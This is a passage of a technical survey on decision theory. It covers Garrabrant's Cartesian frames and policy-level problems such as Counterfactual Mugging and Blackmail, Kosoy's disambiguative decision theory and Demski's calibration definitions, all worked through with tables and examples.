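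Control is a demanding condition. In one of Garrabrant's examples, an agent that knows the weather decides whether to carry an umbrella, and a third column represents a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. Every row contains the meteor world, so the agent can't prevent any proposition that includes this world or ensure any that excludes it. It therefore controls nothing, though it can still ensure "I carry an umbrella or the meteor strikes". The operation Assume can delete the meteor column, which restores the agent's control.

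### Observation as a property of the options

In most formats, the agent receives an input and its output may depend on it. Garrabrant reverses the order, so that an agent observes S if its options include every way of making its behaviour depend on S. Formally, for any two options a₀ and a₁ there must be an option a such that, for every state e,

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

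The option a carries out the instruction "if S then a₀, else a₁".

Let S be "the level is high", a₀ "always open" and a₁ "always shut". The required option has the row "high, open" and "low, shut". The two-row agent has no such row, so it doesn't observe the level. The four-row agent has this row, and every other pair of its rows also combines into a row of the table, because the table contains each combination of a high-level world with a low-level world. So the four-row agent observes the level, although the frame contains no sensor.

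If the sensor can err, the frame has four columns, and each world consists of a level, a reading and the valve position shown here:

| | High, reads high | High, reads low | Low, reads high | Low, reads low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | open | open | open | open |
| Always shut | shut | shut | shut | shut |
| Open only if it reads high | open | shut | open | shut |
| Open only if it reads low | shut | open | shut | open |

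Splicing any two rows along the proposition "the sensor reads high" always gives a row of the table, so the agent observes the sensor's report. To observe the level, the agent would also need the row (open, open, shut, shut), which is not in the table.

Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proves that an agent observes S exactly when the agent can be split into two, one that chooses what to do in worlds where S is true and another that chooses in worlds where S is false. With an error-free sensor, one agent sets the valve when the level is high and the other sets it when the level is low. Each has two possible settings, and the four combinations are the four rows. Poole's rules for TANK have the same structure, with one alternative for each reading.

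An agent with a single option observes every proposition, because a₀ and a₁ are then always the same. The definition covers what an agent can condition its choices on, and a lack of information can't restrict an agent that has no choices to make. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that it sounds wrong to say a powerless bystander observes everything.

### Why no proposition is both controlled and observed

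If the environment has at least one state, no agent both controls and observes the same proposition. Suppose an agent did both for some proposition S.

1. Because it controls S, it has a row entirely inside S and a row entirely outside S. Call these options IN and OUT, and pick any column e.
2. Because it observes S, it has an option a that carries out "if S then OUT, else IN".
3. If a · e is in S, it equals OUT · e, which is not in S.
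4. If a · e is not in S, it equals IN · e, which is in S.

Both cases are contradictory. The option a is like the agent that always defies a perfect predictor's forecast.

The argument works if even one column contains worlds both inside and outside S. Within each column, an observable proposition must therefore be true everywhere or false everywhere, so the environment alone determines whether it is true. This condition is not sufficient, because in the two-row version of TANK the environment determines the level but the agent doesn't observe it.

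The theorem implies that an agent can stop observing something when it gains a new option. Suppose the four-row agent could also divert the inflow, which makes the level low in both columns. The first column then contains worlds where the level is high and one where it is low, so the agent no longer observes the level, even though its sensor works as before. To avoid this, the modeller has to distinguish the level at the time of the reading from the level afterwards.

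*Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020) handles such cases by moving past choices into the environment, an operation called externalizing. At the start of the three-step TANK, the agent observes the first level but not the second, because its first valve setting can't depend on the second level. Once the first setting belongs to the environment, the remaining agent chooses only the later settings and observes both levels. In general, as more choices move into the environment over time, the agent never gains control of a proposition or loses the ability to observe one.

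### Comparing frames

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway, then discovers a third option, a country road. Each world is a number that measures how much the driver likes the outcome.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let C be the frame with the first two rows and D the frame with all three. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions. The function g maps each option in C to an option in D, and h maps each environment state in D to a state in C. They must satisfy

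a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every option a in C and every state f in D, where · and ⋆ are the functions that give the entries of the two tables. The agent of C can then use g to act in D's environment, with the results its own table would lead it to expect.

Mapping each road and each kind of weather to itself gives a morphism from C to D. There is no morphism from D to C, because C has no row with a 6 in every column to match the country road. Garrabrant proves that if there is a morphism from one frame to another, the second agent can ensure everything the first can. Here the driver can ensure a value of 5 in C and 6 in D. The highway stays in the table even though the country road is better in all weather, because a frame describes what the agent could do, whether or not it should.

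#### Duplicate rows and columns

Two frames may differ only because one contains duplicate rows or columns. Garrabrant and colleagues call frames biextensionally equivalent if deleting the duplicates makes them identical up to relabelling. The agent can ensure, control and observe the same things in equivalent frames.

This removes the arbitrary choice of whether policies may depend on the agent's own earlier outputs. If they may, the three-step TANK has 2^42 policies, but they give only 16,384 different rows, which is also the number of policies that depend on the readings alone.

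#### Commitments and teams

If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, the three-row frame shrinks back to two rows. Garrabrant and colleagues call the agent with two options an additive subagent of the agent with three. The environment is the same for both.

A multiplicative subagent is like a member of a team. Suppose two operators each have a valve, and the tank drains if at least one valve is open. Together they control whether it drains. In one operator's frame, the other's choice is part of the environment, so the first can ensure that the tank drains but can't prevent it. Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general notion of subagent and prove that it combines the additive and multiplicative kinds. The larger agent first makes a commitment, and the subagent is then a member of the resulting team.

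### Coarser and finer worlds

The modeller can also change how much detail the worlds contain. If a function p maps detailed worlds to coarser ones, replacing every entry w in a frame's table with p(w) gives a frame over the coarser worlds. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent may ask for chocolate, and the environment determines whether the available fruit is an apple or an orange and whether there is any chocolate, which gives four columns. If the coarser worlds record only the agent's enjoyment, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, columns that differ only in the kind of fruit become identical, and removing duplicates leaves two columns.

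How finely we describe the world can affect what an agent observes. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives the example of an AI that has to say whether a number is prime and gets hot when it computes the answer.

| | Number is prime | Number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Compute, answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Say "prime" without computing | right, cool | wrong, cool |
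| Say "not prime" without computing | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Waste energy, say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy, say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

If the worlds leave out the temperature, the AI observes whether the number is prime, because its options include every combination of right and wrong answers. It doesn't if the worlds include the temperature, because combining the third row for primes with the fourth row for other numbers would require an option that gives correct answers in both columns without any heat, and there is none.

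Control depends less than observation on how detailed the description is. If a proposition can be expressed in both a finer and a coarser description, the agent controls it in both or in neither. If the agent observes it in the finer description, it also observes it in the coarser one, but the reverse doesn't always hold. For example, TANK's agent would no longer observe the tank's level if it could leave the sensor off and the worlds recorded how much electricity the sensor used. Representing inputs this way therefore requires a careful choice of detail, since a realistic agent usually leaves some trace of having looked.

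### NEWCOMB with two environments

Garrabrant and colleagues write Newcomb's problem with the content of the opaque box as the environment's part. One can instead use the predictor's response to the agent's choice, a function that assigns a forecast to each choice. With two choices and two forecasts, there are four such functions:

| | Always forecasts one box | Always forecasts both | Forecasts the actual choice | Forecasts the opposite |
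|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The first two columns are the frame in which the box is simply full or empty, as in Savage's first table. Taking both boxes ensures at least $1,000, and the agent can neither ensure nor prevent the box being full.

If the predictor responds perfectly to the choice, only the third column remains, and the agent controls whether the box is full. It can ensure $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both. The agent can still ensure every proposition it could ensure in the first frame.

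Both frames result from applying Assume to the same table, and the formalism doesn't determine which columns to keep. The modeller decides this by treating the content of the box either as part of the environment or as the combined effect of the choice and the predictor. As with Savage's states, this settles the causal question before the analysis begins.

In the second encoding, the agent controls whether the box is full, so by the theorem about control and observation, it can't also observe this before it chooses. A version with a transparent box therefore needs a different description of the predictor.

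### Limits, criticism and later work

Frames have no probabilities, so neither frame can represent the 99% accuracy in NEWCOMB. Representing an imperfect predictor that responds to the choice requires both the third and fourth columns. Neither option is then better in every column, and the frame doesn't show that the fourth column is rare. Garrabrant and colleagues list a probability measure over the environment's states as future work. For TANK, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for the two columns would be enough to calculate expected costs, but for NEWCOMB, column probabilities would lead back to Savage's two tables.

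A frame also needs a world for every pair of option and state. If K rules out a single cell, the modeller can't leave it blank, and must either remove a whole row or column or choose a different set of states. This is why the perfect predictor requires a new kind of column.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the framework in the Alignment Newsletter, points out that it takes choice as fundamental, so it can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. In the program version of NEWCOMB, for example, the agent returns one particular number, but a frame needs a row and a corresponding world for each number it might have returned. *Time in Cartesian Frames* also acknowledges that frames assume a set of possible worlds, most of which are not real, and that this fits badly with uncertainty about logical facts. It calls connecting frames with logical uncertainty "a major open problem".

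Cartesian frames only partly answer the objection that real agents are embedded in their environments. Each frame still separates agent from environment, but this separation is one of several ways to view the same worlds. *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* argues that claims about what an agent could do presuppose such a view anyway. For example, whether it is possible to drink the tea on a particular table depends on who is asking.

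The mathematics needed one correction, to Garrabrant's claim that an agent that may choose which of two games to play controls only what it could control in one of them. Ramana Kumar found a counterexample with two possible worlds, x and y. The agent can ensure but not prevent x in the first game, and can ensure but not prevent y in the second. It controls nothing in either game, but it controls which world results by choosing between them. Garrabrant withdrew the claim, and nothing else appeared to depend on it.

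In 2021 Garrabrant moved on to finite factored sets, which describe each world as a combination of independent factors and use these factors to define which facts come before others. Filan and Garrabrant discuss how the new framework relates to Cartesian frames in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021).

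## Problems stated over whole policies and decision procedures

A row of a Cartesian frame can represent a single act or a whole policy, with no formal difference between the two. The distinction matters when part of the environment responds to what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. An agent that chooses each act when the time comes may then behave differently from one that chooses a policy at the start, so the problem statement has to specify whether the agent is choosing acts or a policy.

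### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein show the difference with a problem called Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher obtains the source code of an artificial share-trading agent and can predict its responses perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and releases the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

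Suppose the virus is out and the demand arrives. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so an agent that decides at this point pays. Causal decision theory recommends paying because intervening on the payment doesn't change the earlier release. The researcher foresees the payment and so releases the virus.

| Policy | Does the researcher release the virus? | Agent's loss |
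|---|---|---|
| Pay if threatened | yes | $100 million |
| Refuse if threatened | no | nothing |

An agent that compares these two policies in advance refuses. If the researcher misjudges either kind of agent with probability δ, the policy of refusing loses 150δ million on average and the policy of paying loses 100(1 − δ) million. Refusing is better as long as δ is below 0.4, so the prediction needn't be perfect.

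*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that decision theory merges into game theory whenever predictors make counterfactual predictions. The agent's refusal is then a move against the researcher, and it looks irrational only in the branch where the virus is already out. Whether refusing is better than paying also depends on the researcher's policy. If the researcher would release the virus regardless of the prediction, refusing would cost $150 million and paying would be better.

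### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory makes the policy the unit of choice. The agent evaluates every policy with the probabilities it had before receiving any input:

V(π) = Σ P(ω | π) · u(ω), summed over all complete outcomes ω.

The agent then follows the policy with the highest value, whatever it observes. An observation determines which entry of the policy applies, but doesn't change the probabilities used to compare policies.

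In TANK this makes no difference, because opening the valve only when the level is high is both the best policy in advance and the best response to each reading. The two approaches lead to different choices in Counterfactual Mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid after heads.

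After heads, paying only loses $100, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. Paying here is harder to accept than refusing in Counterfactual Blackmail. If the predictor is perfect, an agent whose policy is to refuse blackmail never has to carry out its costly refusal, but an agent that pays the mugger loses $100 half the time and knows when it pays that it will get nothing in return.

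### One format for several theories

In 2025 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, proposed a format in which one can state such problems for several decision theories at once. It has four components:

- a set Ω of outcomes, each a complete description of what happens
- a set Π of policies
- a loss function L, which assigns a number to every outcome, with lower numbers being better
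- for every policy π, an event Ω_π, the set of outcomes in which the agent's behaviour is consistent with π

For Counterfactual Mugging, let the loss be the amount by which the agent falls short of $10,000.

| Outcome | Loss | Consistent with paying? | Consistent with refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, agent pays | 10,100 | yes | no |
| Heads, agent refuses | 10,000 | no | yes |
| Tails, agent receives $10,000 | 0 | yes | yes |
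| Tails, agent receives nothing | 10,000 | yes | yes |

After tails the agent makes no choice, so its behaviour fits both policies, and the events Ω_π can overlap. The table describes only the agent's behaviour, so the predictor's rule has to come from what each decision theory adds.

#### What each theory adds

Functional decision theory adds, for every policy π, a probability distribution ν(π) that gives Ω_π probability 1. The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest expected loss under ν(π). In the example, ν(pay) assigns probability 0.5 to "heads, agent pays" and 0.5 to "tails, agent receives $10,000", so paying has an expected loss of 5,050. Refusing has an expected loss of 10,000, so the agent pays.

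These distributions are the theory's logical counterfactuals, and Kosoy thinks it is unclear how to define them rigorously. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define them with a "logical do-operator", which acts on a graph of logical dependencies much as Pearl's do-operator acts on a causal graph.

Causal decision theory needs the agent's beliefs about which policy it actually has, and a distribution C(π′, π) for every pair of policies. C(π′, π) describes what would happen if the agent's actual policy were π′ but an intervention made it behave according to π. To evaluate π, the agent averages over its beliefs about π′. In Counterfactual Mugging, the prediction depends on π′ and the payment depends on π. Paying and refusing therefore give the same chance of the prize, but refusing lowers the expected loss by 50.

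Evidential decision theory adds a single probability distribution μ over outcomes and needs the problem in extensive form, as a tree of decision points with a set of actions at each. At each decision point, the agent compares policies π by their expected loss given both Ω_π and D, the event that it reaches that point. After heads, this loss is 10,100 for paying and 10,000 for refusing.

Kosoy's own proposal, disambiguative decision theory, replaces μ with a set of "contributions". A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its numbers may add up to less than 1. One can read the missing part as the probability of a contradiction. The set must be closed and convex, and if it contains a contribution, it must also contain every smaller one.

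To translate a problem from functional decision theory, one takes the smallest such set that contains every ν(π). The agent then evaluates a policy in three steps:

1. Take each distribution ν(π′), which describes what happens if the predictor foresees policy π′.
2. Delete the outcomes that are inconsistent with π, without rescaling the rest.
3. Use the largest expected loss that remains.

As a formula, the agent minimises

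max over π′ of Σ ν(π′)(ω) · L(ω), summed over all outcomes ω in Ω_π.

The name refers to the deletion, which removes the ambiguity about what the agent's policy is. For Counterfactual Mugging the calculation is:

| Agent's policy | Predictor foresees paying | Predictor foresees refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 10,100 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,050 | 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 10,000 | 10,000 |

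The agent pays. If the predictor foresees that the agent will refuse, and the coin lands heads, then paying contradicts the prediction. Step 2 deletes that outcome and counts its loss as zero, so hypotheses that the agent's own behaviour would contradict carry less weight in the worst case.

Here, the probability of an inconsistent pair of option and state drops to zero. A Cartesian frame has no counterpart to this step, because it needs a world for every pair.

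### Formally causal, pseudocausal and stable problems

How much these theories disagree depends on how ν varies with the policy. Kosoy calls a problem formally causal if, for any two policies π and π′, the distributions ν(π) and ν(π′) agree on every event inside both Ω_π and Ω_π′. In other words, any outcome consistent with both policies must be equally likely under both.

One step of TANK is formally causal. The policies "always open" and "open only if the level is high" are both consistent with the outcome "high, open", which has probability 0.3 under each. Counterfactual Mugging isn't formally causal, because the outcome "tails, agent receives $10,000" is consistent with both policies but has probability 0.5 under one and 0 under the other.

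NEWCOMB is, perhaps surprisingly, formally causal. The agent always makes its choice, so no outcome is consistent with both taking one box and taking both, and the two distributions have no shared outcome on which they could differ. Kosoy's term "formally causal" therefore has little to do with physical causation. A causal decision theorist can still take both boxes by specifying, through C, that the prediction depends on the agent's actual policy and not on the intervention.

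In a formally causal problem, evidential and disambiguative decision theory choose the same policies as functional decision theory. Causal decision theory does too if C(π′, π) is always ν(π), meaning that the intervention changes everything that changing the policy would.

A weaker condition allows the environment to respond to policies in more ways. A problem is pseudocausal if the distributions ν(π) and ν(π′) are the same whenever every outcome possible under ν(π) is consistent with π′. The outcome then can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero. Kosoy thinks this is natural, because an agent that observes something it considered impossible should conclude that it is facing a different problem.

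Counterfactual Mugging is pseudocausal because the condition never applies. Heads has probability 0.5 under either policy, and what the agent does after heads is inconsistent with the other policy.

A problem is stable if it has a best policy π\* (according to functional decision theory) such that any policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with π\* is also a best policy. Every pseudocausal problem is stable, but some stable problems, such as the transparent versions of NEWCOMB, aren't pseudocausal.

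#### Two versions of Transparent Newcomb

In Transparent Newcomb the agent sees what both boxes contain before it chooses. The predictor may follow one of two rules:

- Full-box version: the predictor adds the million if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full.
- Empty-box version: the predictor leaves the million out if and only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it missing.

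Kosoy simplifies both versions by assuming that the agent takes both boxes in the situation the predictor doesn't ask about, which leaves two policies for each.

In the empty-box version, an agent that would take just the one box even if it saw that box empty always finds it full, takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing it empty receives $1,000. The two policies differ only in a situation the first agent never encounters, so the first agent's result is also consistent with the second agent's policy, and the problem is not pseudocausal. It is stable, however, because the second agent's result, taking both boxes when one is empty, is inconsistent with the best policy.

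In the full-box version this is reversed. An agent that would take only one box on seeing it full receives $1,000,000, while an agent that would take both finds that box empty and receives $1,000. This poor result is consistent with the best policy, which also takes both boxes when one is empty, so the problem is not even stable.

If the loss is the shortfall from $1,001,000, disambiguative decision theory gives both policies in the full-box version a worst-case loss of $1,000,000. Even an agent committed to taking only the full box can't rule out that the prediction was that it would take both, because the agent would then see an empty box and never get a chance to contradict the prediction. The theory is therefore indifferent between the two policies, and Kosoy notes that in a variant it strictly prefers the worse one.

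Evidential decision theory has a different difficulty with these two versions. In both, the agent has to evaluate an act it would perform only in a situation with probability zero, so the conditional expectation it needs is undefined.

Under these definitions, Counterfactual Blackmail resembles the empty-box version. "No virus" is consistent with both policies but happens only if the agent would refuse, so the problem isn't pseudocausal. The problem is stable because the best policy is to refuse, and paying is inconsistent with that policy. Under disambiguative decision theory, the worst case is $100 million for paying and zero for refusing.

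| Problem | Formally causal | Pseudocausal | Stable | Disambiguative choice, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWCOMB | yes | yes | yes | one box |
| Counterfactual Mugging | no | yes | yes | pay |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | no | no | yes | refuse |
| Transparent, empty-box version | no | no | yes | one box if empty |
| Transparent, full-box version | no | no | no | indifferent |

XOR Blackmail, in which paying is only evidence of good news, is pseudocausal but not formally causal, like Counterfactual Mugging.

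#### Repeated problems

A little noise makes the full-box version pseudocausal. Suppose the predictor mistakenly adds the million with probability ε for an agent that would take both boxes. Such an agent then sometimes sees a full box and takes both, which is inconsistent with the policy of taking one.

In a single round, disambiguative decision theory is still indifferent. With ε = 0.01, the worst case is 990,000 for either policy. If the agent faces the problem many times, however, its behaviour has more chances to contradict a false hypothesis. Suppose it always takes one box on seeing it full, and consider the hypothesis that the predictor foresees the opposite in every round. That hypothesis survives two rounds only if the box is empty both times, which has probability 0.99² = 0.9801. The worst average loss per round, over all sequences of predictions, develops as follows:

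| Rounds | Always take one box if full | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| 2 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| 100 | about 366,000 | 990,000 |
| 1,000 | about 36,900 | 990,000 |
| 10,000 | about 4,000 | 990,000 |

The figure for taking one box approaches 1,000, which is the actual shortfall of an agent that always receives $1,000,000.

Kosoy's theorem generalises this, showing that disambiguative and functional decision theory agree on every stable problem once it is repeated enough times. Problems close to being unstable need more repetitions, as this one would with a smaller ε. Kosoy doesn't consider the need for repetition a serious drawback, because an agent has to encounter something repeatedly to learn about it anyway. It is still a limitation for anyone who wants an answer to a problem that occurs only once.

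The theorem also covers problems in which an agent has to coordinate with itself. In Kosoy's example, a predictor shows the agent the result of a coin toss, and the agent presses button A, B or C. C always pays $3. A and B pay $4 if the predictor foresees that the agent would have pressed the same button after the other result, and nothing otherwise. An agent that considers all its policies equally likely expects a match with probability 1/3, so A and B are each worth only about $1.33 to it. It therefore presses C under both causal and evidential decision theory. An agent that is sure it always presses C has even less reason to switch. The best policies, always pressing A and always pressing B, pay $4.

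In this theory, unlike the others, adding the same constant to every loss can change the agent's choices. Outcomes deleted as contradictions always count as zero loss, so a larger constant makes them look better by comparison. As the constant grows, the agent comes to consider only predictions that its policy would certainly not contradict. Kosoy calls this limit idealised disambiguative decision theory. It agrees with functional decision theory on stable problems without repetition, except that it may rule out some policies that tie for best. But it treats a contradiction of probability one in a billion completely differently from one of probability zero, which is why Kosoy thinks it is incompatible with learning.

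#### A standard that does not assume the answer

Using functional decision theory to define the "best" policy is awkward for anyone who thinks that theory is ill-defined. Kosoy instead asks whether an agent would benefit from binding itself in advance. A theory is stable under precommitment in a given problem if an agent following it has an optimal policy that never uses an opportunity to precommit.

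Causal decision theory fails this test in NEWCOMB, where its agents want to commit to taking one box, and evidential decision theory fails it in XOR Blackmail, where its agents want to commit to refusing. Idealised disambiguative decision theory passes in every pseudocausal problem of this kind. The causal agent that pays $300,000 for a contract against taking both boxes is an earlier example of the same instability. The test avoids logical counterfactuals, but a critic can reply that wanting to bind oneself doesn't make the later act irrational.

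### Whether an agent could learn the problem

Kosoy used to be more doubtful about Counterfactual Mugging. In the discussion of *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Kosoy objected to separating the description of the world from how an agent learns it. Kosoy argued that a realistic agent in Newcomb's problem must have learned how the predictor behaves, and that if it faces the problem repeatedly, any standard learning algorithm will end up taking one box because that pays more.

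Counterfactual Mugging was hard to handle this way. The agent would have to learn that the predictor responds to what the agent would have done in a situation that didn't occur, and Kosoy saw no way to learn this from observation. Precommitment would help, because the agent could then observe how the predictor responds to its commitments. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew enough. Kosoy replied that commitments should expire, and doubted that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve the problem. The 2025 format instead makes the foreseen policy part of the agent's hypotheses.

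Later work complicates the claim that learning leads to taking one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a result by Bell and colleagues that, in environments whose rewards depend directly on the agent's policy, algorithms that learn the value of each action can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if the agent wouldn't want to abandon it once sure of following it.

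Whether taking one box is ratifiable depends on what the predictor foresees. If it foresees each actual choice, a learner that occasionally tries taking both boxes finds the opaque one empty. If it foresees only how likely the agent is to take one box, the opaque box is as likely to be full when the agent takes both as when it takes one. The learner then finds that taking both pays $1,000 more, and moves away from taking one. Stating only that the predictor is accurate doesn't distinguish these cases. The 2026 paper implements an agent with infra-Bayesian beliefs for simple Newcomb-like problems, so at least the small cases are now computable.

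### Procedures placed into problems

Kosoy's format evaluates policies from the outside and does not specify what the agent believes when it acts. Demski has proposed definitions that separate this outside evaluation from the agent's beliefs.

A decision-point is a subjective state together with a set of available actions. The subjective state contains the agent's probabilities and utilities, in Savage's format, Jeffrey's format or another. A decision procedure is a function that returns an action for every decision-point. A decision problem is a function, possibly a random one, that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility.

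Most of what philosophers call decision problems are decision-points in this terminology. That suits the view of decision theory as advice, where the theorist tells someone in a given situation what to do. Demski prefers a design view, where the theorist builds a procedure, puts it into problems and sees how well it does. A problem runs by calling the procedure on one or more decision-points. It has no access to the procedure's code, so two procedures that give the same responses get the same results, as in an extensional problem.

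The full-box version of Transparent Newcomb becomes a short program:

1. Call the procedure on the decision-point "the box is full".
2. If it returns "one box", add the million. Otherwise leave the box empty.
3. Call the procedure on the decision-point that matches the box.
4. Return what happened and the money received.

Causal and evidential procedures return "both" in step 1, because an agent that believes the box is full gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. Agents that use these procedures find the box empty and receive $1,000. An updateless procedure returns "one box", and an agent that uses it receives $1,000,000.

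#### Calibration

The subjective state in a decision-point may be wrong about the problem that produced it. It seems unfair to judge a procedure by a bad result that came from false information. Demski therefore calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs the problem gives the procedure match what actually happens when the procedure is used in that problem. There are two ways to make this definition exact.

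Observation calibration associates each call with an observation o. The probabilities in the subjective state must equal the problem's true probabilities given o. If o has probability zero, there is no requirement.

Transparent Newcomb passes for both kinds of procedure. If the procedure would take one box, the box is always full, as the decision-point states. If it would take both, the box is never full, and the predictor may still ask about the observation "the box is full" because it has probability zero.

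The Smoking Lesion problem fails. In it, a genetic lesion inclines people to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and the agent would enjoy it. Suppose that 10% of people have the lesion, and that smoking rates are 90% among people with it and 10% among people without it. Half of all smokers then have the lesion, compared with about 1% of non-smokers. According to the usual account, evidential decision theory recommends not smoking because of this correlation, and causal decision theory recommends smoking.

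In this problem, the causal procedure returns "smoke" whether or not the agent has the lesion, so everyone who uses it smokes, and only 10% of these smokers have the lesion. The figure in the subjective state was 50%, so the problem isn't calibrated for this procedure. An agent that knows it follows causal decision theory must either reject the statistics or conclude that they don't apply to agents like itself.

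Some readers have the opposite intuition about the two examples. One replied to Demski that the Smoking Lesion seems fairly well defined, because an imperfect correlation leaves the agent some freedom, whereas the perfect predictor in Transparent Newcomb makes it impossible to see a full box and take both. Transparent Newcomb is still well defined under Demski's definition, because the program above runs for every procedure and returns a result.

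Observation calibration causes trouble for evidential decision theory, since a calibrated agent gives probability zero to any action it won't take and can't evaluate that action. Demski considers three remedies:

- The procedure never chooses an action of probability zero. The problem can then force it to do anything by giving every other action probability zero.
- The procedure takes every action with at least some tiny probability, as if its hand trembled.
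- Calibration applies to everything except the probabilities of the agent's own actions.

Demski favours the trembling hand because it resembles an agent that learns from experience. The trembling hand also changes the evidential procedure's result in the Smoking Lesion. If the trembling is unrelated to the lesion, 10% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Smoking is then no longer evidence of the lesion, so an agent using the evidential procedure smokes too.

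#### Which call is this?

The other definition, subjective-state calibration, is stricter about imagined situations because it requires a subjective state to be accurate across all the calls in which it occurs, including those made only for a prediction. In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor calls a procedure that takes both boxes to find out what it would do on seeing a full box. There is no full box, so the belief "the box is full" is false in that call.

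One can repair the problem by having the agent believe only that the box appears full and that the agent itself may be inside a prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives a formal definition suited to this idea. The agent chooses a policy π₀, possibly randomised, and "dependants" each follow a policy that is a function of π₀, πⱼ = Fⱼ(π₀). The world moves through states, and in each state one dependant draws an action from its policy.

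For the full-box version, let one dependant be the prediction and the other the actual choice, both with the policy π₀. If π₀ takes one box with probability x, and the agent takes both whenever the box is empty, the expected payment is

x · (1,000,000x + 1,001,000(1 − x)) + 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000 + 1,000,000x − 1,000x².

This is highest at x = 1, so the best policy in advance is always to take one box.

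An agent that can't tell whether it is the actual choice or the prediction may reach the same answer with causal reasoning. Suppose it gives each possibility probability 0.5 and expects the other dependant to take one box. Taking one box yields $1,000,000 in either case. Taking both yields $1,001,000 if the agent is the actual choice and $1,000 if it is the prediction, an average of $501,000. In the discussion of *Operationalizing FDT*, a participant cites a proof for the general claim that causal decision theory ratifies the optimal policy if agents may randomise.

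The result depends on how the agent divides its probability between being the predicted and the real decision-maker, and there are rival rules for this. The definition of subjective-state calibration has to include one of these rules, which Demski regards as a disadvantage. Another disadvantage is that calibration can fail merely because a predictor imagines a situation and then ignores the result. Observation calibration doesn't have this second problem. Demski suspects that observation calibration is also the more general condition, but allows that the two may be equally expressive.

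### Policies and acts as separate questions

Updateless decision theory needn't contradict causal and evidential decision theory if it identifies the best policy and they identify the best act in a given situation. Demski attributes a view like this to Daniel Herrmann. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly holds that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

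In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz applies the distinction to Transparent Newcomb. He argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million dollars. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* goes further and denies that decision theory covers good dispositions or the best way to program an AI. One reader replied that this wins the argument by definition.

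*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives the example that most strongly challenges policy selection. The last person in the universe sees a bomb in the left of two boxes, placed there by a predictor that expected them to take the right one. Taking the left box means slowly burning to death, and taking the right one means some cleaning. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because an agent with that policy almost never finds a bomb there. The policy accepts a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death to avoid the cleaning almost every time, which isn't absurd. But an agent who has already seen the bomb and follows the policy chooses to burn to death to avoid some cleaning. The essay suggests reading such recommendations as commitments, or as cooperation with one's past self, which would explain their appeal without making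 the act rational.

Demski rejects this division of labour, arguing that an agent's decision-points should work together, just as an animal's parts serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Advice that sets an agent's decision-points against each other isn't good advice for the agent as a whole. In Counterfactual Mugging, an agent that refuses to pay after heads saves $100 but loses the $10,000 it would have received after tails.

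This argument works only if the agent after heads still cares about what happens after tails. Demski also allows for agents that care only about the real world and treat the result of the toss as information about which world that is. Such an agent has partly different aims at different decision-points, so refusing can be correct. At one extreme, the agent should update on everything because every fact bears on what it cares about, and at the other it should be fully updateless because its aims are completely settled in advance. Demski describes this picture as unfinished.

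#### Advice for agents who lack self-knowledge

David Lewis also opposed calibration. He was responding to the "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory, which holds that smokers who know their own urge to smoke learn nothing more from the act. Lewis accepted that a Newcomb problem therefore can't arise for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents, and that one can sensibly ask whether their methods will lead them to the right choice.

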